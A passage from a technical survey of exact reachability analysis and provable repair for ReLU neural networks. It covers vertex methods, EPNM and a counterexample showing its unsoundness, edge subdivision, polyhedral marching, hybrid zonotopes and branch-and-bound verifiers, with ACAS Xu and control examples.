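Δy = −(aᵢ·y + cᵢ)aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖²,

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of aᵢ. The target is y + (1 + α)Δy, where α is a small positive number that carries the output slightly past the boundary.

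In the two-neuron example with the unsafe set y ≥ 3, the unsafe triangle has corners (1, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.75, 1), with outputs 3, 3.5 and 3. If α = 0.01, the target at (1, 1) is 3.5 − 1.01 × 0.5 = 2.995. At the other two corners Δy is zero, so the formula leaves their outputs at 3, which is still unsafe. Cutting along the unsafe boundary always creates such vertices, and a program would need a fixed margin to move them.

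### Whether the vertices are enough

Yang and colleagues argue that the vertices represent the whole unsafe region because the output that needs the largest correction is at a vertex. This is true if the unsafe set is a single half-space. The distance to its boundary is then an affine function on each linear region, so it is largest at a vertex.

When several half-spaces define the unsafe set, the correction is the smallest of several distances, and it can be largest between the vertices. If the unsafe set in the same example is 1 ≤ y ≤ 2, the unsafe inputs for which both neurons are active form a strip, and the output at each of its four corners is either 1 or 2. All four corners lie on the unsafe boundary, so their targets equal their current outputs. The output 1.5 in the middle of the strip needs a correction of 0.5, but the new training data doesn't include that correction.

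Retraining also moves the linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the one-input network

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Between −1 and 2, the network's regions are [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Raising the weight in the first term from 1 to 2 changes that term to ReLU(2x − 1) and moves its boundary from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The outputs at the old vertices then no longer determine the outputs between them.

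*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which repairing only the endpoints of an input interval leaves a violation inside it. The output has to stay between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. After the repair, the outputs at the endpoints are about 0.35 and 0.4, but one neuron changes state at x = 2, where the output reaches 0.532.

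The vertices are therefore useful training data, but only the exact analysis at the end of the loop provides a guarantee. The loop has no limit on the number of rounds and may never reach that guarantee. Yang and colleagues leave its convergence as an open problem, partly because training depends on well-chosen settings.

### Repairing collision avoidance networks

HorizontalCAS, whose code and training data are public, is a collision avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu. Yang and colleagues used the code and data to train 45 networks, all with an accuracy above 94%. They then checked three properties, one for a distant intruder and two for an intruder close ahead.

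The loop repaired all eleven networks that violated at least one property. Nine needed only two or three rounds and less than a minute each. N₂,₆ needed 11 rounds and 504 seconds, and N₁,₇ needed 14 rounds and 1,086 seconds. Retraining took most of that time, since the reachability computations for N₁,₇ took only 62 seconds in total.

Accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points and rose for ten of the eleven networks. Some of the gain may come from further training on the original data, which the tests cannot rule out because they include no networks retrained without the added vertices. No repair caused a violation of another property. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the three input sets.

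It is less clear whether the repaired networks give safer advice. According to the paper, a HorizontalCAS network selects the advisory with the highest score, whereas an ACAS Xu network selects the one with the lowest. All three properties require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, which for HorizontalCAS means that it must not be the least preferred advisory. This is reasonable when the intruder is distant. When the intruder is close ahead, however, the corresponding ACAS Xu properties require that "clear of conflict" not be the most preferred advisory. The paper may have misstated either the properties or the selection rule. The tests still show that the loop can remove violations of a given property.

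### Repairing a rocket controller

The second task is the rocket lander. The controller has nine inputs, of which six describe the rocket's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and three are the controller's previous actions. Its outputs set the main engine's power, the engine's angle and the side thrusters.

Each output passes through tanh, which is not piecewise affine. However, tanh keeps the sign of its input, and the two safety properties depend only on the signs of the engine angle and the side thrust. The exact analysis can therefore stop just before the tanh.

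One property covers a rocket that is tilted 6 to 20 degrees to the right and still rotating that way. The controller violates it if neither the engine angle nor the side thrusters act against the tilt. The other property is the same with left and right swapped. Some inputs, such as velocity, have no fixed limits, so Yang and colleagues used the range of states from the controller's original training, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond that range.

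The controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so there are no correct outputs to use as targets. Instead, each unsafe vertex becomes the starting state of a simulated landing, and the controller receives a penalty of −30 whenever it takes an unsafe action. Training mixes these landings with earlier experience to preserve performance.

Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 repairs succeeded, taking two to six rounds and 302 to 2,633 seconds. The average reward rose in 11 of them, but in the worst case it fell by 16.5%, close to the 20% loss that the loop allowed. Removing violations of one property sometimes created violations of the other. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the two input sets are close together but require opposite actions, so a correction in one can spread to the other.

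### Exact regions on two-dimensional slices

Provable repair avoids this kind of search by solving for weights that satisfy the property. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this approach to fairness.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's version needs the exact linear regions, but only on a one- or two-dimensional slice of the input space. For an ACAS Xu network, such a slice might fix both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading and vary only the intruder's position. *SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, describes the tool that computes these regions.

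On a two-dimensional slice, every region is a polygon. SyReNN stores each polygon's vertices in order around the outline, as Baharlouei and colleagues do, so it can split the polygon without a face lattice or an incidence matrix. The images of the vertices may have hundreds of coordinates, but their order stays the same.

On eight slices of an ACAS Xu network, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions per slice, taking about 0.1 seconds for each slice. When Sotoudeh and colleagues stored polygons as inequalities, mapping a single polygon through the first layer took longer than SyReNN took for a whole slice. The plots show the exact boundaries between advisories. One plot revealed an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could trigger a weak left turn towards the intruder.

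Sotoudeh and colleagues also give an algorithm that works in any number of dimensions. It splits a polytope by first splitting its facets. They found that keeping track of all the faces took too much work in higher dimensions.

### Repair as a linear program

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the output within each region and the position of the regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects with a "decoupled" network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation copy determines which neurons are active. The value copy computes the output with those same neurons active, regardless of the signs of its own incoming values.

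If the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. A repair changes one layer of the value copy, so the regions do not move. For any fixed input, the output is then an affine function of the weight changes.

The network also remains affine on each region. If the set of allowed outputs is convex and contains the outputs at a region's vertices, it contains all of the region's outputs. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to the layer that meets the requirement at every vertex, or prove that no change to that layer will work.

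For example, suppose f(x) has to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x between 0.5 and 1.5. The vertices are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the current outputs are −0.5, −1 and −1. Changing the weight in ReLU(x) by δ gives

−0.5 − 0.5δ, −1 − δ and −1 − 1.5δ.

The first output requires δ ≥ −0.2 and the second requires δ ≤ −0.2, so δ = −0.2. The new outputs are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

The program has to check the vertex at x = 1 from both sides, because a decoupled network's output can jump at a region boundary. If the value copy used 2x − 1 instead of x − 1, the output would jump from −1 to 0 there.

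Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, which violates property 8. This property allows only two advisories on its input set. They repaired the network on ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations, which took 21.2 seconds. The repaired network also gave correct advice at 5,176 of 5,466 other points (94.69%) where the original had violated the property. It stayed correct at all of a separate 5,466 test points where the original had been correct. Ordinary fine-tuning fixed slightly more violations but made the network wrong at 650 of the points where it had been correct.

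The guarantee covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional input set. It may also have a gap within the slices, because two advisories are allowed there. A linear program can't express the constraint that either advisory is acceptable, so the published method chooses, at each vertex, the one that the original network favoured. If two vertices of the same region are given different advisories, the repaired network can select a third at points between them. Choosing one advisory for the whole region would prevent this.

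### Repairing whole polytopes

Tao and colleagues extended provable repair to polytopes of any dimension, given by their vertices, while keeping the network's original architecture. Some other methods, such as Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li's REASSURE (2022), make the network much larger. REASSURE adds a patch for each faulty linear region. When Tao and colleagues used it to patch 500 regions of a digit classifier, the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million.

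Their own tool, APRNN, changes the weights so that each polytope lies inside a single linear region, rather than computing the regions. It picks a reference point for the polytope and requires every vertex to have the same activation pattern as that point. By convexity, the whole polytope then has that pattern, so checking the vertices is enough.

Each linear program changes the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Changing the weights of two layers at once would introduce products of unknowns, so the conditions would no longer be linear. In the example with inputs from 1.5 to 3, the first program moves the activation boundary from x = 2 to x = 3, the end of the interval. The second adjusts the output layer so that the endpoints give 0.1 and 0.4. The output now rises in a straight line between them, so it never exceeds 0.4.

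APRNN repaired N₂,₉ on 24 five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds. The repaired network satisfies properties 1 to 4 and 8 on these boxes and gives a single advisory throughout each box. Outside the boxes, it also satisfied the properties at all 169,625 test points where the original network had violated them. However, it violated them at 0.60% of about 284 million points that had been safe.

In a larger test, Tao and colleagues divided the input sets of all five properties into 27,600 simplices. APRNN took 102 seconds to produce a network that provably satisfies every property on its whole input set. They don't report how much the network's other advice changed, which matters because making the network affine on every simplex could remove useful detail along with the violations.

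APRNN can also miss a repair that exists, because it considers only networks that keep each polytope in one region with the chosen activation pattern. A different reference point sometimes helps. The number of vertices is harder to work around. On another digit classifier, letting 16 pixels vary independently produced 65,536 vertices, and the repair took 13,193 seconds.

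## 2023: vertex methods that do not store facets

The vertex methods of 2020 and 2021 store a face lattice or an incidence matrix, mainly to find edges. Two methods from 2023 use neither. The method in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) stores only vertices and recomputes the edges in every layer. It is meant to be exact, but as published it can miss reachable outputs. Berzins's method stores vertices and edges, with a record of each neuron's sign.

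### Exact Polytope Network Mapping

Zago and colleagues call their exact algorithm Exact Polytope Network Mapping (EPNM). It starts from a list of vertices and processes each layer in six steps:

1. Apply the layer's affine map to every vertex.
2. Find the edges by testing every pair of vertices.
3. Add a new point wherever an edge crosses the activation boundary of any neuron in the layer.
4. Add the origin, where every neuron's incoming value is zero, if it lies inside the polytope.
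5. Sort the points into groups by sign pattern. A point where some neuron's incoming value is zero goes into the groups on both sides of that boundary.
6. Apply the ReLU to each group, and remove any points that are not vertices of the result.

Each group then enters the next layer as a separate polytope. Step 3 cuts the edges at all the layer's boundaries at once, while the earlier vertex methods split at one neuron at a time and update the edges after each split.

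EPNM keeps no link between a polytope and its piece of the input set, so it can't trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs.

### Finding edges by optimisation

EPNM tests whether two vertices share an edge by taking their midpoint. If the midpoint can be written as a weighted average of the listed vertices that leaves out at least one of the two, they do not share an edge. In a square, for example, the two diagonals have the same midpoint, so the test rejects both. The midpoint of a side can be written only as an average of that side's two ends, so the test accepts the side.

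The test is correct if every listed point is a true vertex. It gives the right edges for the join of two squares, where counting shared facets accepts four false edges. However, it takes a lot of computation because it brings back the optimisation that a stored incidence matrix avoids. Each pair requires a small mixed-integer program, equivalent to two linear programs, one for each vertex left out. A five-dimensional box has 32 vertices and 496 pairs, so the first layer can require 992 linear programs, whereas a star set needs at most 100 to bound the 50 neurons of an ACAS Xu layer. EPNM also solves a linear program for the origin in step 4 and one for each point in step 6.

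The test can fail if the list contains extra points. If one lies partway along an edge, the test rejects the whole edge and both of its parts. Step 6 removes such points, but the next affine map can create new ones by flattening the polytope. For instance, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ x₁ + x₂ sends the corners of the square to −2, 0, 0 and 2. The test then rejects every pair, including the real edge from −2 to 2.

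Rounding can also cause errors in step 5. A crossing point should have an incoming value of exactly zero, but the computed value may be slightly positive or negative. The published pseudocode has no tolerance for this, so it would put the point in only one of the two groups.

### The ACAS Xu study

Zago and colleagues tested EPNM on property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 24 hours per network. They used a 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon server with 40 available CPUs. The other methods came from an existing Julia library and included ExactReach (the 2017 method by Xiang and colleagues), the over-approximating methods MaxSens and Ai2, and the optimisation methods NSVerify and Duality.

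| Method | Proved safe | Reported unsafe | Timed out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNM | 43 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ExactReach | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| MaxSens | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Ai2 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Reluplex, original results | 41 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reluplex, new run | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Duality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The design also included MIPVerify, another optimisation method, but the paper gives no results for it. All 45 networks satisfy property 1, so the "unsafe" results from MaxSens and Ai2 are false alarms caused by loose bounds.

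Zago and colleagues conclude that EPNM surpasses the state of the art, but they compared it with weak competitors. Reluplex proved 41 networks safe in its developers' tests but none in this comparison, so the version or settings used here were probably much slower. They also left out star sets, ReluVal and the face-lattice method, even though the face-lattice program had already finished all 45 networks in under nine hours in total.

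The verdicts also don't show whether EPNM finds every output. Because no network violates property 1, an algorithm that computed only some of the outputs would correctly report every network as safe.

### Two approximate variants

Zago and colleagues also describe two variants meant to over-approximate the reachable set. Approximate Polytope Network Mapping (APNM) replaces all the pieces in a layer with their convex hull, so it always has one set. The partially approximate version, PAPNM, merges the pieces in groups of a chosen size.

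Merging was expected to save time, but it slowed the computation on ACAS Xu. The table shows how many sets and vertices enter the second and third layers of one network.

| | APNM | PAPNM, groups of 4 | PAPNM, groups of 2 | EPNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets, layer 2 | 1 | 11 | 21 | 42 |
| Vertices, layer 2 | 323 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Sets, layer 3 | 1 | 78 | 117 | 149 |
| Vertices, layer 3 | 313,286 | 85,404 | 21,977 | 2,502 |

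(The published tables label the two PAPNM columns the other way round, but 42 sets in groups of two make 21 sets, not 11.)

The edge test explains the slowdown. EPNM's sets have about 17 vertices each in the third layer, or roughly 130 vertex pairs per set. APNM's single set has about 49 billion pairs, and each requires an optimisation over 313,286 weights.

### The corners that EPNM misses

EPNM is exact only if steps 3 and 4 find every corner of every piece. A cube with all three coordinates between −1 and 1 is a counterexample to the paper's claim that the original vertices, the edge crossings and the origin are enough.

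Let a layer have three neurons with incoming values x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its boundaries divide the cube into eight smaller cubes. The piece where all three neurons are active has eight corners, but EPNM finds only five of them:

- the original vertex (1, 1, 1)
- the edge crossings (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)
- the origin, (0, 0, 0)

It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The convex hull of the five points has volume 1/2, while the true piece has volume 1.

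Some of the missing outputs reappear in other pieces. For example, the input (1, −1, −1) also gives the output (1, 0, 0). But (1, 0.2, 0.2) is lost, because only the input (1, 0.2, 0.2) produces it. Writing h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the layer's outputs, suppose an output is unsafe if

h₂ ≥ 0.1, h₃ ≥ 0.1 and h₁ − h₂ − h₃ ≥ 0.5.

The lost output violates the property, but no output that EPNM finds violates it, because h₁ is at most h₂ + h₃ in the all-active piece and at least one output is zero in every other piece. EPNM would therefore classify this network as safe.

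The gap grows with the number of inputs. In the same example with five inputs and five neurons, EPNM finds 7 of the 32 corners of each piece, and the convex hull of those 7 fills only 1/24 of the piece.

The approximate variants can miss violations too. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5) − 2 ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its output equals 5 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so it ranges from 3 at the corners of the square to 5 at the centre. The edge crossings are the midpoints of the four sides, where the output is 4. The origin test adds nothing, because the first neuron's incoming value is never below 3. EPNM, APNM and PAPNM therefore all give a range of 3 to 4. If outputs of at least 4.5 are unsafe, all three methods miss the violation at the centre. So APNM and PAPNM do not always over-approximate the reachable set, and neither is sound as published.

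EPNM can even miss a piece entirely. If three activation boundaries form a small triangle in the middle of a square, none of the triangle's corners lies on an edge of the square. The origin test doesn't help either, because the three boundaries have no point in common, so EPNM has no points to put in the triangle's group. The numbers of sets and vertices in the ACAS Xu table may therefore be too low.

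### Why the proof fails

The proof starts from the fact that when a single half-space H₁ cuts a polytope P, every new vertex of the remaining part lies where the boundary of H₁ crosses an edge of P. The paper then extends this by induction to all the half-spaces that define a sign pattern.

The mistake is in the second cut. When H₂ cuts P ∩ H₁, the new vertices lie on the edges of P ∩ H₁, but the proof still uses the edges of P, which leaves out the edges that the first cut created.

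In the cube, cutting along x₂ = 0 creates an edge from (1, 0, −1) to (1, 0, 1), across the middle of the face x₁ = 1. The next cut, along x₃ = 0, crosses this edge at the missing corner, (1, 0, 0). A method that splits at one boundary at a time and updates the edges after each split finds this corner without a special rule, and it finds the origin in the same way.

New corners can appear wherever k boundaries meet inside a k-dimensional face of the polytope. EPNM's edge crossings cover only the case k = 1, and the origin test adds only the point where the boundaries of all the layer's neurons meet. Gaines and Bi explain that, apart from degenerate cases, each vertex in a d-dimensional input space lies on exactly d boundaries. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 boundaries per layer, so all of a layer's boundaries almost never meet at one point, and the origin test is of little use there.

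In the paper's illustration, which has two dimensions and two neurons, the only corner inside the polygon is the origin, so the list is complete.

EPNM could avoid the error by splitting at one neuron at a time and repeating the edge test after each split. But it would need up to 50 rounds of edge tests instead of one for each set in an ACAS Xu layer, so the published running times don't show how long a correct version would take.

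Zago and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, dated 27 January 2023, and it contains no correction. They name a Julia package with their code but give no address for it. The package does not appear to be publicly available, so it is unclear whether the code has the same error as the published algorithm.

### Subdividing edges instead of regions

Edge subdivision, which Berzins published the same year, also avoids storing facets, but it updates the edges after every neuron. It keeps one shared list of vertices and edges for the whole input set and never separates the regions.

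For each neuron, the program finds the edges that cross the activation boundary and interpolates the new vertices, as the face-lattice method does. It replaces each of these edges with two shorter ones, then adds the new edges that run along the boundary.

On the cube, the method starts with 8 vertices and 12 edges. The first neuron raises these counts to 12 and 20, the second to 18 and 33, and the third to 27 and 54. EPNM finds only 21 of the 27 vertices because it misses the centres of the cube's six faces. Sharing vertices also saves memory, because storing the eight small cubes separately would take 64 vertices.

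### Using sign patterns to join new vertices

Finding the new vertices is simple, but the program also has to determine which pairs of them to join with edges. A new edge appears wherever the boundary cuts a two-dimensional face, but the program doesn't store those faces. Storing them would be awkward because they can have any number of sides, whereas an edge always has two endpoints.

Berzins identifies the faces from the sign patterns of the edges, which have an entry for each side of the input set as well as for each neuron processed so far. A zero marks a side or boundary that the edge lies on. Replacing one zero in an edge's pattern with a plus or minus gives the pattern of a two-dimensional face that contains the edge. (For the sides of the input set, only the sign that points inwards is allowed.)

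Consider the second neuron in the cube, with the boundary x₂ = 0. It crosses these two edges of the face x₁ = 1:

- The edge from (1, −1, 1) to (1, 1, 1) has zeros for the sides x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1.
- The edge from (1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, −1) has zeros for the sides x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1.

Replacing the x₃ zero in each pattern gives the pattern of the face x₁ = 1, so the program joins the two new vertices, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). EPNM lacks this edge, which the third neuron's boundary crosses at (1, 0, 0).

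A line that cuts through a convex polygon crosses its outline at exactly two points. Each face that the boundary cuts therefore appears exactly twice in the program's list, once for each crossed edge, so the program only has to match identical patterns. The list has at most 2(D − 1) entries per crossed edge, where D is the number of inputs. Comparing every pair of new vertices instead would take memory proportional to the square of the number of crossed edges, which Berzins found infeasible even for moderately sized networks.

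### Speed and limits

In theory, the work for each neuron is proportional to the number of vertices. The program is slightly slower than that because it matches patterns by sorting them. Berzins suggests using hash tables instead.

With two inputs, edge subdivision was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, a tool that splits regions one by one. Hardware may explain part of this difference, since SplineCam keeps its graph structures on the CPU and Berzins used a GPU.

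Berzins also tested random networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and one to ten inputs. Memory was the main limit. He considers the method impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

That limit also depends on the network and the input set. Yarbrough and colleagues counted 734 regions for one network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, and 6,370,164 for another with eight inputs and 512 neurons. Their program listed the second network's regions in 940 seconds. They did not time edge subdivision, because it returns vertices and their stability checks also need each region's half-space representation.

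The vertices are enough to check some safety properties, because evaluating the network at all of them gives the exact range of each output. In the example 5 − |x₁| − |x₂|, edge subdivision finds the vertex at the centre and therefore the maximum of 5. Building the separate output polytopes takes more work, because the program has to rebuild the larger faces from the sign patterns. For some of the test networks, even counting the regions required storing and grouping up to about 100 million cells.

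When a user needs only the surface where an output is zero, the program can discard any edge whose two ends have the same sign at every later neuron, including the output, because no later boundary will cross it. In a network that represents a two-dimensional drawing of a rabbit, this reduced the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228. A verifier could use the same rule to find the boundary of the unsafe part of the input space, but it would have to check the discarded vertices too, because a region can lie entirely inside the unsafe part.

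### Later uses of edge subdivision

Most of the later work concerns shapes rather than safety. *TetraSDF* (Oh, Uh and Kim, 2025) extends the method to networks that represent three-dimensional surfaces. These networks often start by looking up learned features on a grid, which helps them reproduce fine detail. The usual interpolation between grid points is not affine, so the network no longer has linear regions. *TetraSDF* divides each grid cube into six tetrahedra, on which the interpolation is affine. Edge subdivision then starts from the edges of the grid's cells instead of a single box, and each sign pattern also records the grid cell.

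They join two new vertices if their patterns share at least two zeros and agree wherever both are nonzero. In three dimensions, counting shared facets uses the same threshold of two. Their sign test treats an incoming value very close to zero as zero.

*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses Berzins's algorithm to test whether a network computes a convex function. The test requires the activation patterns along each piece of an activation boundary, which it recovers from the sign patterns of the edges without first listing the regions.

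## 2022 to 2026: other methods for unsafe input regions and complete verification

A program can find the unsafe input region without storing vertices. It can keep each linear region as a list of inequalities, describe the whole network with binary variables, or compute only inner and outer bounds on the unsafe region. If the user only wants to know whether a property holds, the program can often avoid visiting most of the linear regions.

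### Walking from one linear region to the next

Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), by Vincent and Schwager, starts from one input and runs the network to find its activation pattern. The pattern gives one linear inequality per neuron, and together these describe the region. RPM then takes three steps:

1. It removes the redundant inequalities. To test a·x ≤ b, it solves a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant.
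2. Each remaining inequality corresponds to a facet. For each facet, RPM works out the activation pattern on the other side.
3. It adds any new patterns to a queue and moves on to the next one.

Every region connects to every other through a chain of shared facets, so the walk eventually covers the whole input set.

Most of the optimisation happens in step 1. A region of an ACAS Xu network starts with 310 inequalities, and each may need its own linear program. A quick bounding-box test can first remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

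In step 2, RPM finds every neuron whose boundary contains the facet and sets its state to match the new side. All other neurons keep their states. This search is needed because several neurons can change state at the same facet. In the six-neuron example that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), moving from positive to negative y at a negative x changes the states of two first-layer neurons and all three second-layer neurons at y = 0.

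RPM needs only the activation patterns to continue the walk, so it can move finished regions to external storage. It finds unsafe inputs by pulling the unsafe conditions back to the region, as the vertex methods do, and adding them to the region's inequalities. Computing the outputs is harder because, if the map has no inverse, RPM has to project the polytope, the operation that slowed down the 2017 method.

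Vincent and Schwager tested four ACAS Xu networks on property 3, running each program on a single core. The times are in seconds.

| Network | Verdict | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | Safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | Safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

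RPM was by far the fastest on the unsafe networks because it stops at the first violation. On the safe networks, where both exact methods had to cover the whole input set, the face-lattice program took about half as long as RPM. nnenum also stops early, and a vertex method could do the same with a depth-first search.

RPM can also skip regions if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning it has a continuous inverse. The inputs that lead to a connected set of outputs then also form a connected set, so RPM only has to explore the neighbours of regions where it has already found such inputs. For a network that predicts ten steps of an oscillator's motion, this reduced the number of regions explored from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one.

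The computation can be long even when a network has few inputs. RPM took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region, to list the 93,298 regions of a two-input network that models a taxiing aircraft and its camera-based controller.

### One set with binary variables

In 2022, Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu used hybrid zonotopes to represent ReLU networks exactly. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

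c + Gξ + Hb, subject to Aξ + Bb = r,

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of b is either −1 or 1. Fixing b leaves a single polytope (or the empty set), so one hybrid zonotope with k binary variables can represent up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

An affine layer only changes c, G and H. For a ReLU, suppose the incoming value z has a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Let s be a binary variable that is 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and write

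z = p − q, with 0 ≤ p ≤ us and 0 ≤ q ≤ −l(1 − s).

If s = 1, then q = 0 and p = z. If s = 0, then p = 0 and z = −q. In both cases, p is the neuron's output. Two slack variables turn the upper limits on p and q into equations, and rescaling puts all the variables in the standard ranges. Each neuron that can change state therefore adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations, including the one that links z to the previous layer.

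For an ACAS Xu network, this gives at most 300 binary variables, 1,200 continuous variables (plus five for the inputs) and 900 equations. The size of the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of how many linear regions the network has.

The program describes the unsafe input region by keeping the input coordinates alongside the outputs and adding the unsafe conditions. In the two-neuron example from the earlier sections, the unsafe set is y ≥ 3 and the binary variables have four possible combinations of values. Only the combination with both neurons active has a solution, and it gives the same triangle as the vertex method.

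Querying the set requires optimisation again. Even testing whether it is empty takes a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Listing the separate polytopes means finding every choice of binary variables that has a solution, and there may be as many of these as there are linear regions. A vertex method finds the polytopes while it builds the set, so it can then plot or measure them directly.

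### Bounding the unsafe region from inside and outside

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes inner and outer approximations of the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. Each approximation is a union of non-overlapping polytopes. If the outputs are unsafe, every input in the inner approximation is a violation, and every input outside the outer approximation is safe.

The method replaces each ReLU that can change state with linear bounds. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

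αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Combining these bounds through the layers gives affine functions of the input that lie below and above the network's output. Each unsafe condition then becomes a linear inequality in the input.

In the two-neuron example, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ ranges from −3 to 3 and z₂ = x₂ − 0.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. With α = 1 for both neurons, the bounds on the output are

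2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 1.75.

If the lower bound is at least 3, the input must be unsafe. Here, the inner approximation is the exact triangle, with area 1/32. With α = 0, the lower bound would be zero everywhere and the inner approximation would be empty, so the program chooses α by gradient descent on an estimate of the approximation's volume.

The outer approximation contains the inputs where the upper bound is at least 3. This is a larger triangle with area 1/6. Splitting the input box tightens it:

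| Input boxes | Area of outer approximation | Share of the input set |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1/6 | 4.2% |
| Split at x₁ = 0 | 1/12 | 2.1% |
| Right half split again at x₂ = 0 | 1/24 | 1.0% |
| Exact unsafe region | 1/32 | 0.8% |

After the second split, the program has proved that at least 98% of the inputs are safe, without finding the exact region. The bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop once they are tight enough.

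Zhang and colleagues use random samples to estimate which part would benefit most from another split. A poor estimate can slow the program down, but it can't invalidate the bounds, because they come from the linear inequalities. The program can split on an input or on a neuron's activation boundary. Input splits work well for low-dimensional problems, but halving a d-dimensional box along every dimension produces 2ᵈ parts, so neuron splits are necessary for images.

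Their example network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and it assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The correct region for the first lot is the unit square. The published lines for the first inner approximation enclose about 60% of this square, and a single input split raises this share to about 84%. A first outer approximation has an area of about 1.39.

With a better choice of input splits, the method took 49.7% as long on average as the group's earlier version to reach the same precision. For networks that classify handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, making fuller use of the conditions from neuron splits improved precision by up to 58.6% on average. Both figures are relative to the group's earlier method, so they don't show how an exact vertex computation would compare on the same problem.

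### Branch and bound

Branch-and-bound verifiers use similar linear bounds, but only to decide whether a property holds. Suppose the property requires some function g of the output to be positive. The verifier computes an affine lower bound on g in terms of the inputs and finds the bound's minimum over the input box, which takes only a sum. If that minimum is positive, the property holds and the verifier can stop.

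For example, let y ≥ 4 be the unsafe set in the two-neuron example. The upper bound x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 1.75 is at most 3.5 on the square, so one calculation proves the network safe. A vertex method would first divide the square into four linear regions.

If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each branch. It drops branches it proves safe and splits the others again, until none remain or it finds a counterexample. Splitting on a neuron removes the gap between that neuron's linear bounds, because the ReLU is affine in each branch.

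The leading verifier of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. The "alpha" refers to the slopes α, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The "beta" refers to multipliers that account for earlier neuron splits. In a branch with z ≥ 0, any β ≥ 0 satisfies

g ≥ g − βz,

so the minimum of the right-hand side over the whole input box is a valid lower bound for the branch. The verifier adjusts β as well, and can thereby use the condition z ≥ 0 without solving a linear program. A graphics processor can bound many branches at once. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and uses mixed-integer programs for some smaller networks.

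Its worst-case running time is still exponential, like that of the exact reachability methods. But it splits only where the bounds are too loose to decide the property, so its running time depends heavily on how close the outputs come to the unsafe set. After a safe verdict, it has no reachable set to reuse for checking another property.

### Splitting the input space along slanted hyperplanes

Input splits are usually parallel to the sides of the box, which can be a poor match for activation boundaries. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show this with a network that computes

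max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

for inputs between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but linear bounds on the whole square give a maximum of 1.5. Splitting the ranges of x and y doesn't fully solve the problem, because some box always contains the corner (1, 1) and part of the boundary y = x. If that box is a square with sides of length s, the upper bound on it is 1 + s/2. The bound approaches 1 but never reaches it.

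Their tool, DCut, cuts along y = x instead. It first changes the input coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then uses linear programs to find the ranges of the new coordinates. These programs contain only the input variables and the cuts made so far, so they stay small even for a large network.

On the part where y ≥ x, the new coordinates alone still give a maximum of 1.5, because their ranges form a rectangle that extends beyond the original square. DCut therefore runs the analysis again in the original coordinates, now treating the neuron as active. The output is then exactly y, which is at most 1. The other part works the same way, so one cut proves the property.

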